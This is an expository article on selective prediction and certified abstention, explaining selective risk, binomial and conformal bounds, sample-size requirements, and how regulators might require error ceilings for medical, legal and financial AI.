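# Selective prediction guarantees and the regulation of high-stakes AI

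## What it means for a model to abstain, and what a guarantee promises

In selective prediction, a model answers only some of the cases it receives and passes the rest to a fallback, usually a human expert, though it can also be a slower and more expensive model. Researchers also call this classification with a reject option, or learning with abstention. Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces it to work by Chow in 1957. Researchers later developed statistical procedures that put a ceiling on how often the model is wrong when it answers. Certified abstention is abstention under a rule whose error rate has such a ceiling, computed by a stated procedure that other people can check.

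Abstention is attractive in medicine, lending and law because errors there have serious consequences and people already know how to do the work without the model. A diagnostic model that cannot tell whether a tumour is benign can send the scan to a radiologist, in one of Rabanser's examples, and a lending model can leave borderline applications to an analyst. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wrong credit score either loses the bank money or denies a loan to someone who should have had it. The paper puts criminal justice, where models estimate the risk of reoffending, in the same class. Lawmakers have tended to require accuracy in such settings without naming a figure. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which Pugnana and colleagues quote, asked for "an appropriate level of accuracy" in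 high-risk systems. A regulator could replace that phrase with a maximum error rate among the cases the model answers.

Could a regulator require certified abstention in medical, legal and financial AI, and what would the requirement achieve? The answer depends partly on what a certificate means, which is easy to misunderstand.

### One thousand cases

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The predictor f takes a case, such as a scan, and returns a label. The selection rule g takes the same case and returns 1 for "answer" or 0 for "abstain". In practice, g usually compares the model's confidence score for the case with a threshold and returns 1 if the score is high enough.

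Suppose a model receives 1,000 scans. It answers 700 of them and passes 300 to a radiologist, and later checks show that 7 of the 700 answers were wrong. The answer rate is the share of cases the model answers, here 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases only, here 7 out of 700, or 1%. In symbols, with E for the average over all cases, the answer rate is φ = E[g(x)] and the selective risk is

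R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ,

where y is the true label and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest version equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the example the top of the fraction is 0.007 and the bottom is 0.7.

Dividing the same 7 errors by all 1,000 scans, instead of the 700 the model answered, gives 0.7%, but this counts the scans a radiologist read as if the model had read them correctly. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) interprets selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, meaning a wrong answer that was not flagged. Neither number includes the radiologist's own mistakes. If the radiologist misreads 30 of the 300 hard scans, the clinic makes 37 errors in 1,000, an overall error rate of 3.7%, while the model's selective risk stays at 1%.

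Raising the threshold makes the model answer fewer cases, usually with a lower error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against answer rate as the threshold moves. Geifman and El-Yaniv give figures for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and labels about 93.5% of them correctly when it has to answer every time. The network answered 96% of the test photographs with a target error of 5%, 85% with a target of 2%, and 79% with a target of 1%. Each further cut in the target lowered the answer rate by more than the last. Going from 6% to 5% lowered it by about two points, and going from 2% to 1% lowered it by six.

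Someone has to choose a point on that curve, and Chow's method does so by assigning a penalty to abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention, then answering with probability p of being right carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the model should answer whenever 1 − p is at most c. With c at 0.05, it answers when it is at least 95% likely to be right. This works if p is known and the penalties reflect the real consequences. Geifman and El-Yaniv object that in many applications nobody can set the penalties sensibly (their example is an autopilot handing control back to the driver), and they fix a target error rate instead.

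Pugnana and colleagues describe the two approaches that don't require setting a penalty for abstaining. One sets a maximum selective risk and maximizes the answer rate within that limit; the other sets a minimum answer rate and minimizes selective risk. A safety regulator would probably choose to limit risk, but that limit alone is easy to meet. A model that answers only three trivial scans in 1,000 and gets them right has a measured selective risk of zero but is of no use to a hospital.

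### Two meanings of "coverage"

Most papers call the answer rate "coverage", but the word has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible answers instead of one. There, coverage is how often these prediction sets contain the true answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) illustrates the method with photographs of fox squirrels, for which the set of candidate labels grows when the model is less certain.

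The two quantities have little to do with each other. A model with 90% coverage in the first sense answered 900 cases out of 1,000, possibly all of them wrongly. With 90% coverage in the second sense, about 900 of the 1,000 lists contained the truth, possibly alongside forty other labels. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, who combine the two techniques, use the word both ways in a single introduction. Other authors have begun to qualify it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) has "selective coverage" for the share of inputs answered, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives "participation" as an alternative. Plainer names are answer rate for the first quantity and set coverage for the second. (The "coverage" in "risk-coverage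 curve" is the answer rate.)

### Reading "error at most 1%, with 95% confidence"

Suppose a manufacturer brings a regulator a certificate with those words on it. The 1% applies only to the cases the model answered, which in the running example are 700 scans. The certificate does not cover the 300 scans that went to the radiologist.

To define "error", someone also had to decide what counts as the right answer, such as a biopsy result or a second doctor's opinion, and whether all mistakes count equally. Rabanser notes that missing a disease is often far more harmful than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test. All 7 errors in the example could be missed cancers. A loss function can give missed cancers more weight, in which case the ceiling applies to a weighted average, but readers can't tell from the 1% figure alone which loss the manufacturer used.

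To compute a bound, the manufacturer needs calibration data, which are labelled cases that were not used in training, because the model has already been fitted to the training cases. The error rate measured on the calibration sample only estimates the true selective risk, which is the error rate the model would show over an endless stream of similar cases. A model whose true selective risk was 1.5% would make seven or fewer errors in 700 answers more than one time in six, so seven errors in 700 answers do not establish a true rate of 1%. A valid procedure has to allow for such luck, so it requires a measured rate comfortably below the ceiling.

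The 95% describes how reliably the procedure works across possible labelled samples, not the chance that a particular patient's diagnosis is right. Geifman and El-Yaniv write their guarantee as Pr{R(f, g) > r\*} < δ, where r\* is the ceiling (1%), δ is the permitted chance of failure (5%), and the probability is over draws of the labelled sample. If a hundred hospitals each collected a fresh sample and ran the same procedure, on average at least 95 would get a threshold whose true selective risk is within the ceiling. The others would exceed the ceiling and could not tell from their own data.

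Many published guarantees have a different form. The standard conformal guarantee is an average over calibration samples as well as future cases, and any single sample can land on the wrong side of the target. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that a procedure aiming for 90% set coverage with 1,000 calibration cases will typically deliver between 88% and 92%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee between these two forms. Its error rate is an average over the final calibration sample and future cases, while its confidence level applies to a separate, earlier set of data, and the paper states that the result gives no guarantee for each individual threshold. Two manufacturers could therefore report the same error rate and confidence level, such as "1%, 95%", and be making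 different claims.

The procedure also needs checking. Wang and colleagues construct an exact counterexample to an earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints, in which the rule for picking the threshold lets the error rate exceed its target even though the data are well behaved.

"Well behaved" here means exchangeable. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes a sequence of cases as exchangeable if it is "equally likely to appear in any order". If the calibration scans and next month's scans are exchangeable, then once they are shuffled together with the dates removed, nobody could sort old from new better than by guessing. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite archive. A new scanner can break exchangeability, as can selling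 the model to a hospital with older patients. After such a distribution shift, the original bound no longer follows from the proof.

The guarantees require nothing comparable of the model. The bound holds even if the model is badly trained or secret, which is much of the appeal for a regulator who cannot inspect a company's network.

### Averages and individual patients

Even a valid 1% guarantee applies only to the average over all patients whose cases the model answers. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. Suppose 70 of the 700 answered scans belong to patients under 25 and 630 to older patients. If all seven errors were in the younger group, its error rate would be 10% and the older group's would be zero, but the selective risk would still be 1%.

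In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients on average but wrong for every patient under 25. As Barber and colleagues remark, a patient who gets a bad prediction would take no comfort from knowing that someone else's very precise prediction balances it out.

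A conditional guarantee holds for cases with given features, such as one age group. The most demanding version would hold for every individual, whatever their combination of features, but Barber and colleagues report a known impossibility. Without assumptions about how outcomes vary between similar people, any method that gives this guarantee for numerical predictions must return ranges of infinite expected length at almost every point where the features vary continuously. This is because no calibration patient matches the new patient exactly, and the data can't rule out a sudden jump in outcomes at precisely that patient's age and history.

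Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% accuracy within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get this is to require 99.5% accuracy across the whole population, because even if every error fell in one such subgroup, the errors would affect at most 5% of it. They proved that no method does essentially better, and ranges that wide may be of little practical use. These proofs concern prediction ranges, but selective risk has the same averaging problem.

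Guarantees for groups named in advance are a more modest, attainable goal. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a form of conformal prediction that aims for the required set coverage in each listed group, using racial and ethnic groups in a medical classifier as their example. This requires enough data from each group. Seventy answered scans from young patients are far too few to support a 1% ceiling on their error rate, since a model that erred on 2% of such patients would make no mistakes on 70 of them about one time in four.

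### Scores, probabilities and refusals

A model can abstain when its confidence score falls below a threshold, but the score alone guarantees nothing. The most common score is the largest of a neural network's softmax outputs, which are positive numbers that sum to one and so look like probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates call these outputs a "heuristic" notion of uncertainty because the network may have overfitted them badly. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds for any score, but its usefulness depends on how well the score ranks cases. If the scores are noise, a model that is wrong 6% of the time overall is wrong about 6% of the time at every threshold, and it can meet a 1% ceiling only by abstaining on everything. Wang and colleagues warn that even a good ranking does not by itself control the error rate among accepted answers.

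People also confuse guarantees with calibrated probabilities, and the term "calibration data" adds to the confusion. A model's probabilities are calibrated if, among the cases it rates at 90%, about 90% turn out right. A model that assigns 94% to every case and is right 94% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities give no basis for choosing which cases to decline. More generally, Rabanser points out that adjusting the scores without changing their order cannot fix a bad ranking. The model still accepts cases in the same order, so the risk-coverage curve does not change.

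Language models complicate the vocabulary further, because they decline requests for reasons unrelated to the chance of error. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts any refusal to answer as abstention, whether the question has no answer, the model lacks confidence or the request conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), defines abstention more narrowly. It tests models on questions that nobody could answer definitively, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the owner has not mentioned its weight, and distinguishes abstaining on these from refusing for reasons of policy, safety or copyright.

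A certificate should use the narrower definition of abstention. A chatbot that refuses every question about drug doses because company policy requires it might have answered most of them correctly. Because these refusals depend on the topic, they can lower the answer rate without lowering the selective risk.

Even with policy refusals set aside, someone has to decide which replies count as answers. Kirichenko and colleagues treated a reply with caveats or a partial answer as a possible abstention, and used a second language model to sort the replies. That model was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled by hand. Its sorting errors could easily outnumber the wrong answers allowed under a 1% ceiling.

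## Proofs about errors among the cases a model answers

The mathematics of abstention began with machines for reading cheques. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) worked out when such a machine should identify a badly printed character and when to reject it (reprinted in Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow gives each outcome a weight, which is highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. Misreadings can also differ in weight, since taking a four for an asterisk may be less serious than taking it for a nine.

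Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. Chow's rule is to answer only if p, the probability that the most likely answer is right, is at least 1 − c. No other rule has a lower average penalty, because Chow's rule picks the action with the lower expected penalty in every case. If a wrong diagnosis is fifty times as bad as a referral to a radiologist, c is 0.02, and the model should answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right.

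In 1970 Chow published a second paper, on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under the rule, each further cut in errors requires more abstentions than the last. Suppose c is 5% and the cut-off moves just enough for the model to decline 20 more cases. Each of those cases had roughly a 5% chance of error, so declining them prevents about one mistake. Once c has fallen to 1%, preventing one mistake takes about 100 more abstentions. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the same pattern on small photographs.

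All of this assumes that the true value of p is known, which it never is for a real patient. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A diagnostic model might then need more confidence to call a tumour benign than to call it malignant. Separate thresholds can improve the trade-off, but a regulator still wouldn't know what error rate to expect.

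### Answering only when no doubt remains

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how often a model could answer if it had to be right every time. They assumed that the data contain no noise, meaning that some rule in a known collection labels every case correctly and the only problem is finding it.

Suppose the true rule is "treat everyone whose blood pressure is above t", where t is a whole number from 101 to 200. There are 100 candidate rules, and each labelled patient can eliminate some of them. A patient with a pressure of 150 who needed treatment eliminates every t of 150 or more. If only the values from 138 to 141 remain after many patients, the remaining rules all agree about a patient at 120 or at 160, so the model answers. They disagree about a patient at 140, so it abstains. The true rule is never eliminated, so a unanimous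 answer cannot be wrong.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no other strategy with the same certainty of zero errors answers more often. If two surviving rules disagree about a patient, either could be the true one, so any answer could be a mistake. They also proved a floor on the answer rate. With |F| candidate rules and m labelled cases, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

answer rate ≥ 1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

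For the 100 blood pressure rules, 10,000 labelled patients and a δ of 0.05, the floor is 99.3%.

This floor is uninformative when there are infinitely many candidate rules, and El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed an example in which the answer rate is exactly zero. The candidate rules are straight lines that divide a plane in two. The cases lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with one class on each arc. However many points are labelled, the arc bulges slightly between any two neighbours. Some of the surviving lines cut off that bulge and others miss it, so they disagree about new cases and the model has to decline practically all of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener did obtain a useful floor for better-behaved data, such as mixtures of bell-shaped clusters. They concluded that, in general, very low error rates may require abstaining on more cases than many applications can tolerate.

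The assumption of no noise also fails in medicine. Two patients with identical scans can have different diseases, so no rule based on the scan is always right. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to noisy data by no longer requiring zero error. Under certain conditions, their strategy performs as well as the best rule in the collection, though that rule might be wrong 10% of the time. Under those conditions, the share of cases it declines also shrinks as the amount of data grows. The exact strategy is too hard to compute in practice, so they approximated it.

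### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv got a usable number in 2017 by attempting less. They took a trained model and its confidence score as given, and used labelled data only to choose a threshold and to bound the error rate above it. Their procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, goes like this:

1. Run the model on m calibration cases and sort them by confidence.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the cases at or above it, and the errors among them.
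3. From those two counts, compute an upper bound on the true selective risk.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more cases. Otherwise raise it. Halve the remaining stretch of the list each time, which takes about 13 rounds for 5,000 cases.

The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors in n independent answers. If the model made e errors, the bound b is the solution of

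Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to e,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the chance that a model with a true error rate of b makes e errors or fewer. If the true rate were any higher than b, a result this good would have a chance below δ.

For the clinic whose model made 7 errors in 700 answered scans, b is about 1.9% when δ is 5%, so the clinic can certify a ceiling of 1.9% but not 1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that this exact calculation gives the tightest possible bound in their setting. Hoeffding's inequality, a common shortcut, would give 5.6% for the same scans. The exact formula requires every error to count equally. Weighted losses, in which a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm, need other bounds, including some from conformal methods.

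Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, but someone who tries ten thresholds and picks the most attractive can have a higher chance of choosing one whose bound is too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by k, the number of thresholds tried. The k chances of failure then add up to at most k · (δ/k) = δ, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their published proof is weak here because it assumes each threshold was fixed before anyone saw the data, whereas the search uses the result at one threshold to choose the next. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking for a list of thresholds in advance and splitting δ across the list. The guarantee would then cover whichever threshold the manufacturer used from the list.

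The best-known result in the 2017 paper concerned ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 labelled images and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. They certified an error rate of at most 2% for the ResNet-50 network, which answered 59% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. When only the top guess counted, the network answered 26% of the images under the same 2% limit. The error rate on fresh images stayed under the limit in both cases, at 1.9% and 1.6%. Image classifiers have improved a great deal since then, so these answer rates are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure works the same way on newer models.

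The theorem assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from a single population. *Trading via Selective Classification* (Chalkidis and Savani, 2021) applied the procedure to half-hourly price movements of gold, copper and three other metals, so that a trading program would take no position when its model was unsure. In simulated trading, the selective models were more accurate than those that always answered, and earned better returns for the risk they took. However, successive half-hours in a market are not independent draws from a fixed population, so the theorem doesn't bound the error rate on future prices.

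### How many labelled cases a certificate needs

When the model makes no errors, the binomial equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, which gives n = ln δ / ln(1 − b). For a 1% ceiling with 95% confidence, n is 298.1, so the manufacturer needs 299 answered cases without a mistake. Each error raises the number of answered cases needed. Because the model declines some cases, the manufacturer must divide that number by the answer rate to get the total number of labelled cases to collect. The table gives the figures for 95% confidence, with totals for models that answer 70% and 20% of cases.

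| Ceiling on selective risk | Thresholds tried | Errors found | Answered cases needed | Total at 70% answered | Total at 20% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 299 | 428 | 1,495 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 473 | 676 | 2,365 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 628 | 898 | 3,140 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 528 | 755 | 2,640 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 2,995 | 4,279 | 14,975 |

(The totals are averages, because the number of cases a model answers varies from sample to sample.)

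Lowering the ceiling on the error rate tenfold requires ten times as many cases. Testing more thresholds has a smaller effect. Ten thresholds raise the requirement from 299 cases to 528, and a hundred raise it to 757. A manufacturer can avoid this increase by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled cases and testing only that threshold on a fresh set. Fixing the threshold first can also reduce the number of labels needed, because selective risk depends only on answered cases. A hospital could run the model on new scans and pay for expert labels only where the model gave an answer.

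A good model can easily fail the test with the smallest sample. If its true selective risk is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has about a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 answers and failing. With 1,312 answered cases, the test allows seven errors, and the same model passes about two times in three. Manufacturers with good models therefore have a reason to collect far more than the minimum number of cases.

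They also have to fix the sample size beforehand. A manufacturer might plan for 299 answered cases, find an error, carry on to 473, find another, and carry on to 628. It would then be running three tests instead of one. A model whose true error rate was just above 1% would pass at one of the three stages about 9% of the time, although each stage alone has a false pass rate of no more than 5%.

### What a poor confidence score costs

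The bounds on errors among answered cases are valid regardless of how good the confidence score is. But Geifman and El-Yaniv note that with a badly skewed score, the bound can be far from the target, which leaves the manufacturer with a valid certificate for an error rate that is too high. To lower that rate, it has to decline cases the model would have got right.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this loss against an ideal ordering, in which every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. If a model is right on a share a of all cases, then with this ordering it makes no errors until its answer rate reaches a. At any higher answer rate φ, it has to include wrong predictions, and its accuracy is a/φ. The network that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested on small photographs was right about 93.5% of the time. With ideal ordering,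 it could have answered about 94% of the photographs within a 1% error ceiling, but it answered only 79%.

Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall in accuracy at a given answer rate the selective classification gap, and prove that it is at most the sum of five terms. The first is noise in the cases themselves, which no model can remove. A scan, for example, may not contain the information needed for a diagnosis. The second is error from a model too simple to capture the patterns in the data. The third, ranking error, is the accuracy lost when the model answers some cases and declines others on which it would have done better. The fourth is chance variation in a finite test sample, and the fifth combines the effects of imperfect training and distribution shift. An auditor can't treat the sum as an exact breakdown of what went wrong, because it is only an upper limit and the terms affect one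 another. A larger network, for instance, can capture more patterns and often ranks cases better too.

Their experiments were mostly on images. Larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, and photographs on which human labellers disagreed lowered the curve. They also compared ways of producing the confidence score. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It made the probabilities considerably more accurate but left the gap to the ideal curve almost unchanged, because it barely alters the order of the cases by confidence. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most.

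An auditor could check for ranking error directly by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. According to Rabanser and Papernot, if the second model predicts those mistakes better than the original confidence score does, the ranking could be improved. Their analysis counts all errors equally, and they leave differences in how much harm errors do, which matter a great deal in diagnosis, to future work.

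### Two ways to write the requirement

A regulator could cap the selective risk or fix a minimum answer rate. In symbols, with φ for the answer rate, R for the selective risk, r for the cap and φ₀ for the minimum:

capped risk: maximize φ, subject to R ≤ r;
fixed answer rate: minimize R, subject to φ ≥ φ₀.

Pugnana and colleagues call these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that when the true probabilities are known, both have the same kind of solution as Chow's problem. The model gives its best answer when its chance of error on a case is below a cut-off, and abstains when it is above. For cases exactly at the cut-off, it may have to choose between the two at random. The three formulations differ only in where the cut-off falls.

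Under capped risk, the cut-off for an individual case is generally higher than the cap, because very safe cases offset riskier ones in the average. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients each have a 0.1% chance of a wrong diagnosis from the model, and the other 100 each have a 9% chance. The expected number of errors is 0.9 + 9 = 9.9, so the model can answer all 1,000 patients under a 1% cap, and it must do so if the rule also requires as many answers as possible. If the regulator finds a 9% risk unacceptable for anyone, it also needs a limit on individual cases. Enforcing that limit requires trustworthy individual probabilities, which the binomial bound does not provide.

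A fixed answer rate is easier to verify. A hospital can tell whether the model answers a case without knowing the correct label, so it can set the threshold from unlabelled scans. For a 70% answer rate, it picks the score that 70% of the scans exceed. The radiologists also know roughly how many scans will be left for them. But a fixed answer rate doesn't control the error rate, and a weak model has to answer cases it should decline.

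Neither form points to a technique that a regulator could prescribe. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, all in the fixed-answer-rate form, and found that none was clearly best. The differences among most of the methods were not statistically significant.

The two forms can also be combined. A manufacturer could use unlabelled cases to set a threshold at which the model answers 70% of them, then test the model at that threshold on fresh labelled data against a 1% ceiling on its error rate. Because only one threshold is tested, no correction for testing several would be needed, and 299 answered cases without an error would be enough. A model that could stay under 1% only by answering three scans in a thousand would fail.

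## Proofs about prediction sets and other controlled risks

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed in the late 1990s, lets a model return a list of possible answers for a doctor to choose from instead of declining uncertain cases. A manufacturer could turn the lists into an abstention rule by letting the model answer only when its list has a single entry. However, the guarantee for the lists doesn't carry over to those single answers, so bounding the errors among answered cases requires other methods.

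### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained model unchanged and uses calibration data only to set a cut-off. It starts from a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is higher when answer y fits case x less well. Angelopoulos and Bates use one minus the probability that the model assigns to y. If a model gives a scan probabilities of 70% for benign tumour, 25% for malignant tumour and 5% for cyst, the scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95.

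To get lists that contain the true answer in at least a share 1 − α of cases, the method works like this:

1. Compute the score of the true answer for each of n calibration cases.
2. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
3. For a new case, list every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration scans and an α of 0.1, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the list for the scan above contains both kinds of tumour but not the cyst.

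To see why this works, suppose someone later learns the new scan's true diagnosis and computes its score, bringing the total to 100 scores. If the scans are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The list contains the true diagnosis when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99. This happens when its rank is between 1 and 90, which has a probability of exactly 90%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise the probability that the list contains the true diagnosis.

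If the calibration sample is too small, k is larger than n and the list has to include every possible answer. Guaranteeing set coverage of 99% without listing every answer therefore takes at least 99 calibration cases.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores are random noise, the lists are random selections of labels, long enough to contain the true label at the chosen rate. But whoever builds the lists has to fix the score before looking at the calibration data. In an exercise from the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, someone calibrates two models on the same sample and keeps the one with the smaller error on it. Each model's guarantee was valid on its own, but the guarantee no longer holds for the model selected this way. A company that tries several models before release could easily make this mistake.

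### How much depends on the calibration sample

The 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as patients, and the rank argument also shows how much coverage varies from one calibration sample to another. If the cases are independent draws and there are no ties, we can replace each score by its percentile in the whole population. The calibration scores then become n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the true set coverage is the k-th smallest of them, which has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

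With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 901 and true set coverage follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. Coverage is below 90% for slightly under half of all calibration samples and below 88% for about one in fifty. With only 99 cases, the standard deviation is about 3 points, and coverage is below 85% for 6% of samples.

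A regulator who wants 95% confidence that the particular lists a hospital will use have at least 90% coverage can ask for a higher cut-off. With 1,000 cases, using the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st lowers the chance that true coverage is below 90% to just under 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this stronger guarantee needs independent draws, whereas exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee. They also show that full conformal prediction does not give the stronger guarantee without further assumptions. This older version avoids setting data aside by retraining the model for every candidate answer. The split version is therefore a safer basis for a certificate, although it uses the data less efficiently.

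### Why 90% set coverage allows a 14.3% error rate

Suppose a model's lists of possible diagnoses for 1,000 patients have a set coverage of 90%, so they miss the true diagnosis for 100 patients. The model gives 700 patients a single diagnosis and 300 patients two possible diagnoses. Doctors act on the single diagnoses and investigate the other 300 patients further. If every two-diagnosis list includes the true diagnosis, all 100 misses are among the 700 patients with a single diagnosis, for an error rate of 100/700, or 14.3%.

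The misses could also all fall on the 300 longer lists, and then all 700 single diagnoses would be right. Set coverage of 90% allows either case. In general, if a share φ of patients get a single diagnosis, the error rate among them can be as high as α/φ. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% this way with 700 single diagnoses in 1,000, the manufacturer would need set coverage of 99.3%. But raising the coverage makes the lists longer, so fewer than 700 patients would still get a single diagnosis.

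Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring set coverage separately for lists of different lengths, which would expose the problem in this example. A manufacturer could also use "the list has one entry" as its selection rule, count the errors among single answers on fresh labelled cases, and apply the binomial bound to that count. The resulting certificate would be valid, but its proof would rest on the binomial bound rather than on conformal prediction.

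### Conformal risk control

Leaving out the true answer is only one way for a list to fail. A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, and a hospital may care about the share of them that the model misses. Conformal risk control extends the conformal method to losses of this kind. A setting λ determines how readily the model lists a finding. As λ rises the list grows, so the share of missed findings can only stay the same or fall. The method picks the smallest λ for which

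R̂(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases and B is the largest loss possible. With 1,000 cases, a B of 1 and a target of 10%, the average loss on the calibration cases may be at most 9.91%. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 10%.

The small correction comes from assuming that the new case has the largest possible loss, B. The formula is equivalent to (n · R̂(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where the left side is the average loss over all n + 1 cases under that assumption. When the loss is 1 for a list that misses the true answer and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

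This guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. A related method, risk-controlling prediction sets, instead keeps the true risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ over those samples. For each λ, the manufacturer computes an upper confidence bound on the true risk, then chooses the smallest λ such that the bound is below α at that value and all larger ones. The manufacturer doesn't have to correct for checking many values, because the true risk only falls as λ rises and so crosses α at a single point. The chosen λ can be too small only if the bound at that point is below the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ.

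### Why selective risk needs a different test

Selective risk has no such single crossing, because it can rise when the model becomes more cautious. Suppose the clinic whose model made 7 errors in 700 answers raises the confidence threshold, and the model now declines another 100 scans, all of which it had read correctly. The 7 errors remain, so the error rate rises from 1% to 7/600, or 1.17%. Conformal risk control doesn't apply to a loss that can rise in this way.

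Angelopoulos and Bates use a more general method, Learn then Test. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true selective risk is above the ceiling, and the manufacturer may use the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The method keeps the chance of approving even one bad threshold at or below δ. One way to do this is to divide δ among the thresholds, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did.

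Angelopoulos and Bates use a less conservative method. They test thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can approve a threshold whose risk is too high only if it wrongly approves the strictest such threshold, which happens with probability at most δ.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a 1% ceiling on the error rate with 95% confidence and lists four thresholds in advance. At 0.99 the model answers 500 cases with one error and passes, because one error requires at least 473 answered cases. At 0.98 it answers 650 with two errors and passes again, since two errors require 628. At 0.97 it answers 760 with four errors and fails, since four errors require 913. Testing stops there, and the manufacturer certifies 0.98. If the manufacturer had split δ evenly among the four thresholds, one error would have required 636 answered cases and two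 errors 810, so neither 0.99 nor 0.98 would have passed.

The scan's order and starting point both matter. A scan that starts at a threshold with fewer than 299 answered cases fails immediately, even if the model made no errors. The manufacturer should therefore choose the starting threshold before anyone counts the errors, using either separate data or the number of cases above the threshold.

### Selective prediction with losses of any size

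The binomial calculation treats every error as equally bad. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, present a method called SCoRE for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as the rescaled squared error in a predicted hospital stay. SCoRE can control either of two averages. Let L be the loss if the model answers a case, and let ψ be 1 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. For a batch of m new cases, the two are:

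marginal deployment risk: E[L · ψ];
selective deployment risk: E[(sum of L · ψ over the batch) / (number of cases answered, or 1 if none)].

Marginal deployment risk averages the losses over all cases, including those the model declined. In the clinic with 7 errors in 1,000 scans, it would be 0.7%. Bai and Jin recommend it for organizations with a fixed budget for total losses, but they acknowledge that it allows a model to answer a few comparatively risky cases. A model that answers one case in five could meet a limit of 1% while being wrong in 5% of its answers. Selective deployment risk is the average loss per answered case, and in large batches it is close to selective risk.

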